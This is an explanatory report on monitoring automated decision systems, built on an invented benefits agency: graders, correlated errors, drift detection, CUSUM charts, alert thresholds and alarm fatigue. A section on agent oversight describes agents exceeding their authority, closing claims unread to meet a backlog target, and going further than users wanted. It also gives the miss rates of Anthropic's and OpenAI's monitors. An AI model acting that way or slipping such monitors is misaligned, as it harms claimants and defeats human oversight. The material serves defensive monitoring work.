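A false-alarm rate of 36% is too high for a busy hospital, and Fang and colleagues proposed telling radiologists to distrust the tool only when disagreement was strong. The value of doing this depended on how common bleeding was. With bleeding in 5% of scans, they calculated a false-alarm rate of 1.4% and a relative gain in accuracy of only 0.41% for scans where the tool had reported no bleed. The calculated gains assume that radiologists correct the errors flagged to them, which nobody measured. Even so, the information would be new to many hospitals. According to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing real time monitoring of clinical AI*, a policy brief on the same study, many radiology tools are used with little monitoring, so clinicians have to work out for themselves which results to trust.

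The two models can run at the same time, so the delay is small. The main difficulty is getting training data. Fang and colleagues had up to 18,370 scans with known answers, and performance levelled off only after about 10,000. The benefits agency has millions of old decisions, but unless staff check them, a second model trained on them will repeat the first one's faults.

### Language models that grade outputs

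When an output is a letter or a set of notes, there may be no single correct answer to compare it with. Deployers increasingly give such texts to a second language model, called a grader, along with written criteria, and ask it to find problems. The agency could ask a grader whether a refusal letter gives a reason and whether the evidence supports that reason. This takes seconds per case, or longer if the grader reasons at length.

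Graders are much better at judging what a text contains than at noticing what it leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues at the company Composo, 2026) tested them on notes that AI software writes from recordings of medical consultations. Omissions are the most common error in such notes, according to published audits. The researchers made pairs of notes that differed by one error. In 293 pairs they removed a fact from one note, and in 202 they added or altered something. They then measured how often a grader gave the flawed note a lower score than the other, with 0.5 equal to guessing. Across eight grader designs, the rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 for additions and alterations, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions.

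In real use there is no complete version of the note to compare with, and on single notes none of the eight reliably flagged incomplete notes more often than complete ones. Rewording the instructions or having several graders vote made little difference. Fox and colleagues attribute this to omissions leaving no text for the model to examine. They got better results by having the software first list the facts in the recording and then look for each one in the note. A version that checked each fact separately caught 24.6% of the incomplete notes, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. Another version that did everything in a single request caught 36.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

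Many faulty benefit refusals happen because the system ignored evidence. Asking a grader "Is anything missing?" would probably find few of them. The agency should have the grader list the evidence in the claim, such as a rent agreement and a disability certificate, and then ask it whether the decision considered each item.

Graders can also be far too strict. Afrasyab had three physicians rate a sample of the same medical answers without seeing the grader's labels. The grader flagged every answer the physicians considered unsafe, though there were few of these, and it also flagged 45% of those they considered safe. At the same rates, it would raise 8,910 false alarms a day at the agency. When a model from another company graded the answers, the measured benefit of the cautious prompt shrank from 24.7 percentage points to 13.1. A grader like this may be useful for a first pass, but the agency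 shouldn't use it to measure how often its decisions are wrong.

### Why detectors miss the same faults

Suppose the agency has two detectors that each catch 80% of faults. The first misses 40 of the day's 200 faults. If the second detector's misses are unrelated to the first's, it catches 32 of those 40, and the two together miss only eight. If both tend to miss the same faults, the second might add almost nothing.

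Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33%. On another set, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

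Models learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to pick up the same misconceptions. Two detectors built on one base model share even more, since further training changes only part of what the base model learned. Kim and colleagues found that errors overlapped more between models with the same developer or architecture. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different developers, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

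A model grading another model's answer will accept a mistake it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that such graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

Buying the second model from another supplier helps less than one might expect. In the same data, models from different developers already agreed on wrong answers often, and sharing a developer raised that rate by only two to seven percentage points. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate quantities and detected no extra correlation between models of the same family.

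The second detector will probably work better if it uses different evidence. Another language model reviewing case 48213 could count the same payslip twice, but a simple comparison with the tax record, which listed one job, would reveal the mismatch.

### Checking an agent's actions before they run

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using other software. At the benefits agency, an agent might search tax records, write to an employer and change a claimant's bank details. A check on its final decision would come too late if the agent had already sent private information to the wrong address.

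The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published its *Technical primer*, an introduction to the subject, in December 2026. The primer explains that effective monitoring can detect when a system makes mistakes, attempts actions it has no authority for, or pursues a strategy that nobody approved. The benefits agent would be making a mistake if it changed the wrong person's bank details, and exceeding its authority if it opened medical files it didn't need. It would be pursuing an unapproved strategy if it was told to reduce the backlog and began closing claims without reading them. Each closure might look normal, so the monitor needs access to the instructions and the earlier steps as well as the latest action.

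Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that language models now commonly serve as monitors, reading the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. AISI cautions that many of these techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one of the few checks with published error rates, used in Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. Actions that only read information go ahead at once, and so do edits to files inside the user's project, which the user can review and reverse. Everything else goes to a separate model, which receives the user's requests and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. This model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, with instructions to block when in doubt. It reviews the action again, with careful reasoning, only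 if the first judgement was to block.

Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' work and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The quick judgement alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and missed 6.6% of the 52 cases. Adding the second look cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 10% to about 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. The check could make the same mistake if a claimant asked a benefits agent to "update my details" and the agent replaced her bank account.

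In August 2026 Anthropic compared its automatic check with human reviewers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands, one of which the researchers had replaced with a clearly dangerous one. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automatic check stopped 89%. Careful specialists might do much better, since people tire of approval requests and these testers had nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

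OpenAI also runs quick checks before thorough ones. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal agents that begins with probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity. A model-based reviewer comes next, followed by two stages of automated investigation and then a human response.

### Checking before the decision or alongside it

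A blocking check must finish before a decision takes effect. If it raises an alert, the agency can hold the decision before it affects anyone. A parallel check runs while the decision takes effect, so it causes no delay, but staff then have to undo any faulty decision it finds.

For most benefits decisions, the delay from a blocking check matters little. If the system decides a case on Monday and payment is due on Friday, the claimant won't notice that a grader added ten seconds. Delay matters more for agents. If an agent takes 300 actions to complete a task and each check lasts two seconds, the checks add ten minutes, which is a good reason to exempt harmless actions.

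The agency might arrange its checks as follows. The delays are rough.

| Check | Added delay | How the invented agency runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and input checks | Under a second | Blocking, on every decision |
| Confidence cut-off | Almost none | Blocking, on every decision |
| Second model | Little, if both models run at once | Blocking, on decisions to stop a payment |
| Language-model grader | Seconds to a minute | Blocking for letters that reveal an address; parallel for refusals of new claims |
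| Check on an agent's action | A second or more per action | Blocking for anything the agency can't undo, and skipped when the agent only reads permitted records |

The grader runs in parallel on new refusals because holding them would not protect the claimant. Blocking checks also add a point of failure, since a crashed check holds up every decision that depends on it. The agency should decide beforehand which decisions may go ahead without the check.

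When a chatbot talks to people in crisis, each reply should be checked before it appears, even if the person waits a few seconds longer, because the operator can't take back a dangerous reply once it is on someone's screen. Other monitoring takes place only after the work is finished. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies use models to review transcripts of what their agents did, and people then examine whatever the models flag. This leaves time for a slower, more thorough search, and can reveal that an agent has been doing something wrong for days.

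## Detecting drift and faults that fall on particular groups

The benefits agency has to count faults across many cases and compare the count with the normal level to see that its faults have doubled from 200 a day to 400. Checks on single decisions cannot show this increase.

### How a system gets worse

A system can lose accuracy slowly as the people it serves change. Suppose the agency's system was trained on claimants with one steady job, and each year more claimants live on several small, irregular incomes. It will misread a few more cases every month, without a noticeable jump in errors on any one day. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which performance fell over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but warns against reading this as the share of deployed tools that will get worse.

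A broken data feed can cause harm overnight. If the tax office renames a field, a benefits agency's software may record every income as zero, and the system will approve thousands of claims it should refuse. A check for missing information won't catch the error, because each file looks like that of a person with no earnings. But the share of claimants recorded as having no earnings will jump from perhaps 30% to 100%, and anyone monitoring that share would see the change at once.

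*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes similar failures at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group that runs 17 of its own radiology algorithms more than 10,000 times a week. Two of these algorithms stopped running. In one case, staff had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the routing software no longer recognised it. In the other, a change to the technical architecture had cut the algorithm off. The team noticed both failures from a weekly email of run counts and from control charts. Before this monitoring began, radiologists often had to report missing results themselves.

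A third algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, kept failing on images from a new type of CT scanner. Specialists then had to draw the outlines from scratch, and the median time per case rose from 19 minutes to 44. Each failure looked unique when reported, and the team found the cause, very large images with thin slices, only when it compared scanner settings across a year of cases. These signals show whether an algorithm ran, which is much easier to monitor than whether its answer was right.

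A supplier's update can improve or worsen a model's performance. *The impact of updated imaging software* tested models for diagnosing breast cancer on ultrasound data from the old and new versions of a supplier's software. Two models did better on the new version and one did worse. Before the benefits agency accepts a new model, it can run the old and new models on the same 5,000 recent cases. If they disagree on 100, staff need to check only those 100 to learn which model makes fewer mistakes, though this won't reveal faults that both models share.

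### Changed inputs and changed right answers

Drift comes in two forms. Data drift changes the mix of cases, written P(*x*), where *x* stands for the facts of a case. Concept drift changes P(*y* | *x*), the chance that *y* is the right answer given those facts, so the same case can now have a different right answer.

A monitor can detect data drift from the inputs alone. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which divides cases into bands and adds up, over all the bands:

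**(share now − share before) × ln(share now ÷ share before)**

If self-employed people rise from 10% of claimants to 30%, their band contributes 0.22 and the band for everyone else contributes 0.05. The total of 0.27 is above 0.2, the standard alarm level in industry according to *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026).

Concept drift leaves no such trace. Suppose the system still applies the March income limit in April, and 200 of the day's claimants have incomes between the old limit and the new one. The same kinds of people apply as before, and the system refuses the same share of them with the same confidence. There are now 400 wrong decisions a day, but nobody can detect this without knowing the right answers, because every figure that a monitor could compute from the inputs and outputs is unchanged.

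Data drift can also be harmless. If a factory closes and its former workers all claim at once, the inputs change sharply, but the system may handle those claims well. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) notes that detecting drift does not establish its cause or consequences.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows that input monitors can perform poorly. In its simulation, the share of a model's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%. Monitors on 22 input features raised scattered alerts even before the drift began, and the alerts were unrelated to the size of the drift. A detector that used outcomes raised an alarm soon after the decline started if outcomes were available instantly, but several steps late if they took a week. With delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health care, it raised no alarm before the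 simulation ended.

### What to watch while outcomes are delayed

The agency's appeals take months, so it needs earlier evidence about which decisions were right. The best source is its audit sample of 200 decisions a day. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests randomly auditing the X-rays that AI clears without a radiologist, because people report too few problems with medical devices to rely on incident reports alone.

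Auditors should decide each case before they see the system's answer, because automation bias will otherwise make the fault rate look too low. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation* of digital pathology tools likewise has a qualified person re-read cases unaided. The audit should also judge the system's original decision, even if a reviewer has since corrected it, or good reviewers' corrections will hide the system's decline. The audit will still miss some faults. For example, a forged payslip that misleads the system may also mislead auditors who see the same document.

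A daily sample of 200 is also small. At the normal fault rate of 1%, it contains two faults on average, but none on 13% of days and five or more on 5% of days. A month's 6,000 audits give a much more precise estimate, 1% plus or minus about 0.25 percentage points.

The override rate, the share of decisions that reviewers change, takes no extra work to collect, but it depends on the reviewers as well as the system. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, had eight readers at two groups of British hospitals accept or reject AI findings on stored chest X-rays, in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed level at one site but rose at the other, from about 70% to 83% according to the fitted model. Without the right answers, the researchers couldn't tell whether readers at the second site had learned to trust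 a good tool or had stopped checking it. Similarly, if the agency's override rate fell by half, the rate alone wouldn't show whether the system had improved or the reviewers had become less careful.

Complaints can reveal new kinds of fault, but they are a poor measure of how common those faults are. People whom the agency overpays rarely complain, and a newspaper story can double a week's complaints when nothing else has changed. Participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore automated feedback surveys unless they are unhappy. Others don't report problems because it is too much trouble or they don't know they can.

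The agency can also estimate accuracy from the model's confidence scores, if they are calibrated. An average confidence of 99% over 20,000 decisions implies 200 faults, and a fall to 98.5% implies 300. This estimate is available the same day and covers every case. It can work when the mix of cases shifts towards kinds that the model already often gets wrong, provided the scores remain calibrated for those kinds. It fails under concept drift, because the model's confidence does not fall when it applies the March income limit in April. Staff should therefore keep comparing the scores with the audit results.

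### Adding up the evidence with a CUSUM chart

One day's audit is too small to show that the fault rate has doubled, and waiting a month for a better estimate would let 6,000 extra faults through. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence case by case. Manufacturers use it to watch for defective parts. It works like this:

1. The agency chooses the normal fault rate, 1%, and a rate it wants to detect quickly, 2%.
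2. It gives each audited case a value. A fault is twice as likely at 2% as at 1%, so each fault adds ln(0.02 ÷ 0.01) = ln 2, or about 0.693. A sound decision is slightly less likely at 2%, so it adds ln(0.98 ÷ 0.99), which is about −0.010.
3. It keeps a running sum that starts at zero and never falls below it: **new sum = max(0, old sum + value of this case)**.
4. The alarm sounds when the sum reaches 5.

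On an average day at the normal rate, two faults add 1.39 and 198 sound decisions subtract 2.01, so the sum falls by 0.62. At a 2% fault rate, four faults add 2.77 and 196 sound decisions subtract 1.99, so the sum rises by 0.78. The table shows one possible week, with the sum updated once a day for simplicity.

| Invented example | Faults in 200 audits | Change | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, fault rate 1% | 2 | −0.62 | 0 |
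| Day 2, fault rate 1% | 1 | −1.33 | 0 |
| Day 3, fault rate rises to 2% | 5 | +1.49 | 1.49 |
| Day 4 | 3 | +0.08 | 1.57 |
| Day 5 | 4 | +0.78 | 2.35 |
| Day 6 | 6 | +2.19 | 4.54 |
| Day 7 | 4 | +0.78 | 5.32, alarm |

The sum was last at zero on day 2, so the rise probably began on day 3. Staff can start from that date when they correct earlier decisions.

Without the floor at zero, 100 normal days would take the sum down to about −62, and after the fault rate doubled, the sum would need 80 days to climb back to zero. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (Butt, 2026) uses the same formula to look for dishonest traders, and cites a proof that no other method has a shorter worst-case delay for a given average time between false alarms.

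With a threshold of 5, the chart needs about 1,090 audits on average to detect a rise to 2%, or 5.4 days at 200 audits a day. If nothing changes, a false alarm comes about once in 58,000 audits, or every 290 days. Individual waiting times vary widely around these averages. Crowder (2023), in *Statistical Framework for Planning a Shelf Life Program with Binary Performance Data*, prefers the median because the waiting times are so skewed. At the agency, half of all first false alarms would come within about 200 days, and one in ten within the first month.

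The calculation also assumes that the agency knows its normal fault rate, as *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) points out for CUSUM charts in general. If the true normal rate were 1.3%, the chart would give a false alarm about every five weeks. A few months of audits before the chart goes live would prevent this.

Auditing 1,000 cases a day would shorten the delay, but false alarms would come five times as often if the agency kept the threshold at 5. Raising the threshold to 6.6 would bring them back to one every 290 days. The staff hours below assume half an hour per audit.

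| Audits a day | Threshold | Days to detect 2% | Days to detect 1.5% | Days between false alarms | Staff hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 5.4 | 16 | 290 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.1 | 3 | 58 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 6.6 | 1.5 | 5 | 290 | 500 |

When the fault rate doubles, the agency makes 200 extra wrong decisions a day. The larger sample would therefore prevent about 780 of them each time this happened, but it would take 400 more staff hours every day of the year. That is probably too much to do permanently. It makes more sense for the two weeks after a new law or a new model version, when the agency knows in advance that the risk is higher.

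Prathapan, a researcher at the US Food and Drug Administration, presented a tool that lets an organisation calculate its own CUSUM parameters from an acceptable false-alarm rate and estimate the resulting detection delay.

CUSUM charts can also track a system's outputs when there are no audits. Luis and colleagues did this for two commercial X-ray products at one of their sites. They adjusted for patients' age and sex so that a run of older patients would not look like a change in the AI. Most findings were stable, but one product showed drift on three findings and the other on one. The team ran many charts without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of these signals may be due to chance, and none of them shows that accuracy changed.

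An alarm from audits is better evidence, but it still doesn't identify the cause. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using a CUSUM chart to track how often clinicians disagree with a language model that grades clinical notes. A rise could mean that the grader, the system that writes the notes, or the mix of patients has changed, and the paper recommends reviewing all three.

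### Why daily significance tests raise false alarms

Suppose the agency instead tests each day's 200 audits separately and raises an alarm at five or more faults. On a normal day the chance of an alarm is 5.2%, close to the 5% that researchers usually accept in a single test. Because the agency repeats the test every day, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 80%, and there is one every 19 days on average.

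Requiring seven faults would increase that to 233 days. Detecting a doubling of the fault rate would then take nine days on average, compared with 5.4 for the CUSUM, because the test discards earlier evidence each morning. Reynolds and Stoumbos showed in 1999 that a CUSUM on individual items detects changes substantially faster than the traditional chart on grouped samples.

Pooling all the audits so far and testing the total every day doesn't solve the problem. Random variation moves the total up and down, so each new test is another chance for a false alarm. With a fixed 5% significance level, there will eventually be one even if nothing changes.

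Singh measured false alarms in detectors that compare inputs, using 30 simulated days of census data with no drift. With 50 cases a day, the population stability index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 cases it did so on 12 days, and with 300 on none. An agency that computes the index for a small office or a small group of claimants could therefore get an alarm every day even without drift. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole spread of values, gave false alarms on fewer than one day in 30 at every sample size.

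A common remedy is to divide the 5% limit by the number of inputs tested. Singh reports that this reduces false alarms but misses more real drift. But the paper's detailed results list the same number of false alarms with and without the correction, so the paper is weak evidence on this point.

Sequential tests are designed for repeated checking. The CUSUM limits how often false alarms come on average. Other sequential tests limit the chance of *ever* raising one, for example to 5% over the system's whole life, but they take longer to detect a real change. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) proves that such a detector must require stronger evidence as time passes, and that its delay grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the change. For a change after a year of the agency's audits, the formula gives a delay on the order of 3,600 audits, or 18 days. The agency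 can investigate a false alarm every nine months, so the CUSUM suits it better. The stricter guarantee makes sense where an alarm automatically triggers a drastic action, such as withdrawing a medical device.

### Watching small groups

A sharp rise in faults within a small group hardly changes the overall fault rate. Suppose 2% of the agency's claimants, 400 a day, send documents in a foreign language, and a worse translation tool raises their fault rate from 1% to 5%. The 16 extra faults a day raise the agency's overall rate from 1% to 1.08%, and the main CUSUM chart will almost certainly not raise an alarm.

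The group needs its own chart. For a rise from 1% to 5%, each fault adds ln 5, or 1.61, to the score, and each sound decision subtracts 0.041. With a threshold of 5, detection takes about 110 audits. But a daily random sample of 200 contains only four people from this group, so detection would take almost four weeks, and the group would receive about 550 wrong decisions in that time. If the agency instead audits 40 of the group's cases each day, detection takes less than three days.

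Oversampling means choosing more cases from a group than its share of the total. It doesn't have to take more staff time, because the agency could draw the other 160 audits from the remaining 19,600 decisions, although the chart for everyone else would then need 6.8 days to detect a doubling.

The agency must also correct for oversampling when it calculates the overall fault rate. Suppose a month's audits find 60 faults in 1,200 cases from the group (5%) and 48 in 4,800 other cases (1%). Pooling the audits gives 108 faults in 6,000 cases, or 1.8%, which is far too high because the group accounts for only 2% of all decisions. The agency should instead weight each rate by the share of decisions it covers, which gives 2% × 5% + 98% × 1% = 1.08%.

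Even large datasets can contain very few useful cases from a small group. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo and colleagues, 2025) used CUSUM charts to follow a model's performance in simulated batches of mammograms. The main dataset held 217,672 images, but only 19 images with suspicious findings came from American Indian or Alaska Native patients. Missing one more of those 19 would lower the model's catch rate for that group by about five percentage points, so a change of that size could easily be due to chance.

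The number of audits a group needs depends on how rare the faults are. Luis and colleagues required at least 383 X-rays per group, which is enough to estimate a proportion to within about five percentage points. That margin is too wide for a fault rate of 1%. To estimate that rate to within half a point, the agency would need about 1,500 audits per group.

The agency should also count wrong refusals separately from overpayments, because two groups can have the same overall fault rate while one mostly loses money it is owed and the other mostly receives too much. The agency can only run these checks for characteristics it records, which may not include language or disability. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* quotes a hospital interviewee whose model did very well on one group and stopped working when tried on others, a comparison that requires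 a record of who belongs to which group.

Each extra chart adds false alarms. At 40 audits a day, the chart for one group gives a false alarm about every 250 days. With 20 such groups, the agency would need 800 audits a day and would get a false alarm about every 12 days. Raising every chart's threshold from 5 to 8 would reduce the overall rate to about one false alarm every 250 days, but detecting a rise to 5% in any one group would then take between four and five days.

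## Setting thresholds so that alerts can be handled

A drift chart that gives one false alarm every nine months is easy to handle. Checks on single decisions are harder to manage because the hypothetical benefits agency runs them 20,000 times a day. At that volume, even a small false-alarm rate produces hundreds of alerts. Many of these checks score each decision, and the agency chooses the threshold at which a score triggers an alert. A low threshold catches more faults but also sends reviewers more decisions that were fine.

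### Why most alerts are false

The table compares two settings of one monitor at the agency, which makes 200 wrong decisions and 19,800 right ones each day. Precision is the share of alerts that point to real faults.

| Invented example | Setting A (low threshold) | Setting B (high threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's catch rate | 90% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Alerts on real faults, per day | 180 | 150 |
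| False alarms, per day | 990 | 198 |
| Precision | 15% | 43% |

Setting A looks accurate, yet about 85% of its alerts are false. Right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so 5% of the right ones is a far larger number than 90% of the wrong ones. The general formula is a form of Bayes' theorem:

**precision = (fault rate × catch rate) ÷ (fault rate × catch rate + (1 − fault rate) × false-alarm rate)**

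If 10% of decisions were faulty, setting A would have a precision of 67%. If the provider instead fixed half of the system's faults, setting B's precision would drop from 43% to 27%, although the monitor would be working exactly as before. When precision falls, staff should therefore check the audit sample before concluding that the monitor has got worse.

### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

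Hospitals have struggled with this problem for years. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hospitals that use it face the same choice of threshold as people who monitor another system for mistakes.

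Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and published the results in 2021. Its AUROC, the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, was 63%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Epic's fact sheet gave 76% to 83%, and guessing would score 50%. Part of the gap arose because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the team considered too imprecise, as one of the researchers explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which the model, at standard thresholds, caught 33% of cases with a precision of 12%.

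Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 stays at four US health systems, and it outperformed the old version at all four. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, precision was between 13% and 26%, depending on the site, compared with 7% to 14% before, so most flagged patients still did not develop sepsis. Older results are also still cited. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a later meta-analysis that put the sepsis model's AUROC at 0.65, and Epic replied that most of the studies in it had tested first-generation models. More than 100 organisations were still using the original sepsis model in August 2025.

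Precision at the four sites also depended heavily on how common sepsis was. MetroHealth in Cleveland had a false-alarm rate of 4%, and Oregon Health & Science University had one of 12%. But MetroHealth's precision was lower, 20% against 26%, because only 1.8% of its patients had sepsis, compared with 6.4% in Oregon. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

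Results also depend on whether researchers count patients or predictions. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covers the untuned second version at three hospitals around Boston. Precision was 14.5% per patient but only about 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for every true one. A benefits agency that rechecks a claim whenever a document arrives should likewise plan its workload from the number of alerts rather than the number of claimants.

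### What a review is worth

Low precision alone is a poor reason to raise a threshold. Even if only one alert in seven is correct, the alerts may be well worth reading if reviewing them takes little effort and the harm is serious.

Say that a review costs *c*, a fault does harm worth *H*, and reviewers catch a share *r* of the faults put in front of them. If the probability that a decision is faulty is *p*, a review prevents harm worth *p* × *r* × *H* on average. The review pays for itself when this is more than *c*, which gives the rule:

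**raise an alert when p > c ÷ (H × r)**

At the agency, a review costs 10 euros, a fault does 500 euros of harm, and reviewers catch 80% of the faults they see. A reviewer should therefore look at any decision whose chance of being wrong is above 10 ÷ (500 × 0.8), or 2.5%. This threshold is probably lower than most managers would guess. The rule works only if the monitor's probabilities are calibrated.

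Each kind of fault should have its own threshold. An underpayment that does 50 euros of harm is worth a review only if its probability is above 25%. For a wrongly stopped payment that does 5,000 euros of harm, the threshold is 0.25%. That is below the agency's average fault rate of 1%, so a person should review every decision to stop such a payment unless the monitor's estimate of the fault probability is below 0.25%. The cost rule supports the agency's plan to hold payment stops for people with no other income.

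The same figures allow a comparison of the two settings over a whole day:

| Invented example, per day | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | 1,170 | 348 |
| Cost of reviews | €11,700 | €3,480 |
| Faults stopped | 144 | 120 |
| Faults that get through | 56 | 80 |
| Harm from those faults | €28,000 | €40,000 |
| Total cost | €39,700 | €43,480 |

Setting A costs 3,780 euros a day less overall than setting B. Its reviews cost 8,220 euros more, but it stops 24 more faults, at about 343 euros for each extra fault. If the average fault caused less than 343 euros of harm, setting B would be cheaper.

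This calculation leaves out the correct decisions that reviewers mistakenly overturn. If they overturned 2% of the correct decisions they reviewed, setting A would create about 20 new faults a day and setting B about four. Setting A's advantage would shrink from 24 faults a day to eight, and avoiding eight more faults at 500 euros each would not justify the extra reviews.

### What money values leave out

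The figure of 500 euros is an average, and the harm is greater for claimants who would be evicted over a small missed payment. If the agency measured harm by the amount of money withheld, claimants with small payments would get the highest thresholds and the least protection, however much they depended on the money. Some harms, such as a false accusation of fraud, have no obvious monetary value.

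There is also an objection in principle, which is that a claimant who is legally entitled to a benefit remains entitled to it even when checking her case costs more than the mistake. "The review wasn't cost-effective" would be a poor answer to her and probably a poor defence before a tribunal. Gaube and colleagues describe the goals of oversight as reducing risks to safety, health and fundamental rights, and say an organisation can make safety its primary goal and efficiency a secondary one.

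The agency can apply that order by setting minimum standards first, then using the cost rule to choose only among settings that meet them. For example, it might require the monitor to catch at least 90% of wrongful payment stops among people with no other income, in every group large enough to measure. That would rule out setting B for those decisions, even if the cost comparison favored it.

The calculation is still useful because it shows a price that would otherwise stay hidden. An agency that chooses setting B to save on reviews lets 24 more people a day receive a wrong decision to avoid spending 343 euros on each of them, and its managers should have to defend that figure openly.

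### What happens when reviewers see too many false alarms

The comparison assumed that reviewers catch 80% of faults under both settings. But setting A gives them more than three times as many alerts, and most of the cases they open have no fault. If their catch rate under setting A fell to 65%, they would stop 117 faults a day, compared with 120 under setting B, and the agency would still be paying for 822 extra reviews a day. At 500 euros of harm per fault, setting A loses its cost advantage once its reviewers' catch rate drops below about 76%.

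This decline is usually called alarm fatigue. People who receive many useless alarms respond to them slowly or not at all. Most of the research concerns bedside monitors in hospitals. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in 77 intensive-care beds for a month and counted 2.56 million, of which 381,560 made a sound. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms about heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. Even true alarms could be useless, since 93% of the 168 genuine episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heartbeat, were too short to need treatment. The paper also describes a patient whose death made the news in 2010. The monitor had given several low-heart-rate alarms, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them.

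For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues recorded 210 hours of video of 36 nurses at a children's hospital. Of the alarms about a child's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the ordinary ward required no action. Nurses who were out of the room took longer to respond when the same child had set off more of these alarms in the previous two hours. Alarm fatigue would explain this, but the study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were. It may also be reasonable for a nurse who has seen a baby's movements set off 40 alarms to finish what she is doing before she checks the next one.

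A larger study from the same hospital suggests that nurses were using this kind of judgement. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms about lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for the rest. Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of the shift. People can evidently keep responding quickly to important alarms if they can identify them.

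Reading alerts on a screen is closer to the agency's work. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed about 1.3 million reminders that software had shown to 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. For every additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one. When the share of repeated reminders rose by five percentage points, acceptance fell by 10%. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. This points to overload and repetition as the problem, more than a gradual loss of interest. (Acceptance is an imperfect measure, of course, since some reminders deserve to be dismissed.)

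Researchers disagree about whether people respond worse to alarms because of their number or their low precision. Stanton varied both in a laboratory study, *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*. People detected the important alarms equally well whether these made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the total, but how fast alarms arrived did affect detection. By contrast, in the driving experiments of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, warnings that included false alarms didn't help people, even when they were 80% reliable. The agency doesn't need to settle this to compare its two settings, because setting A has both more alerts and lower precision.

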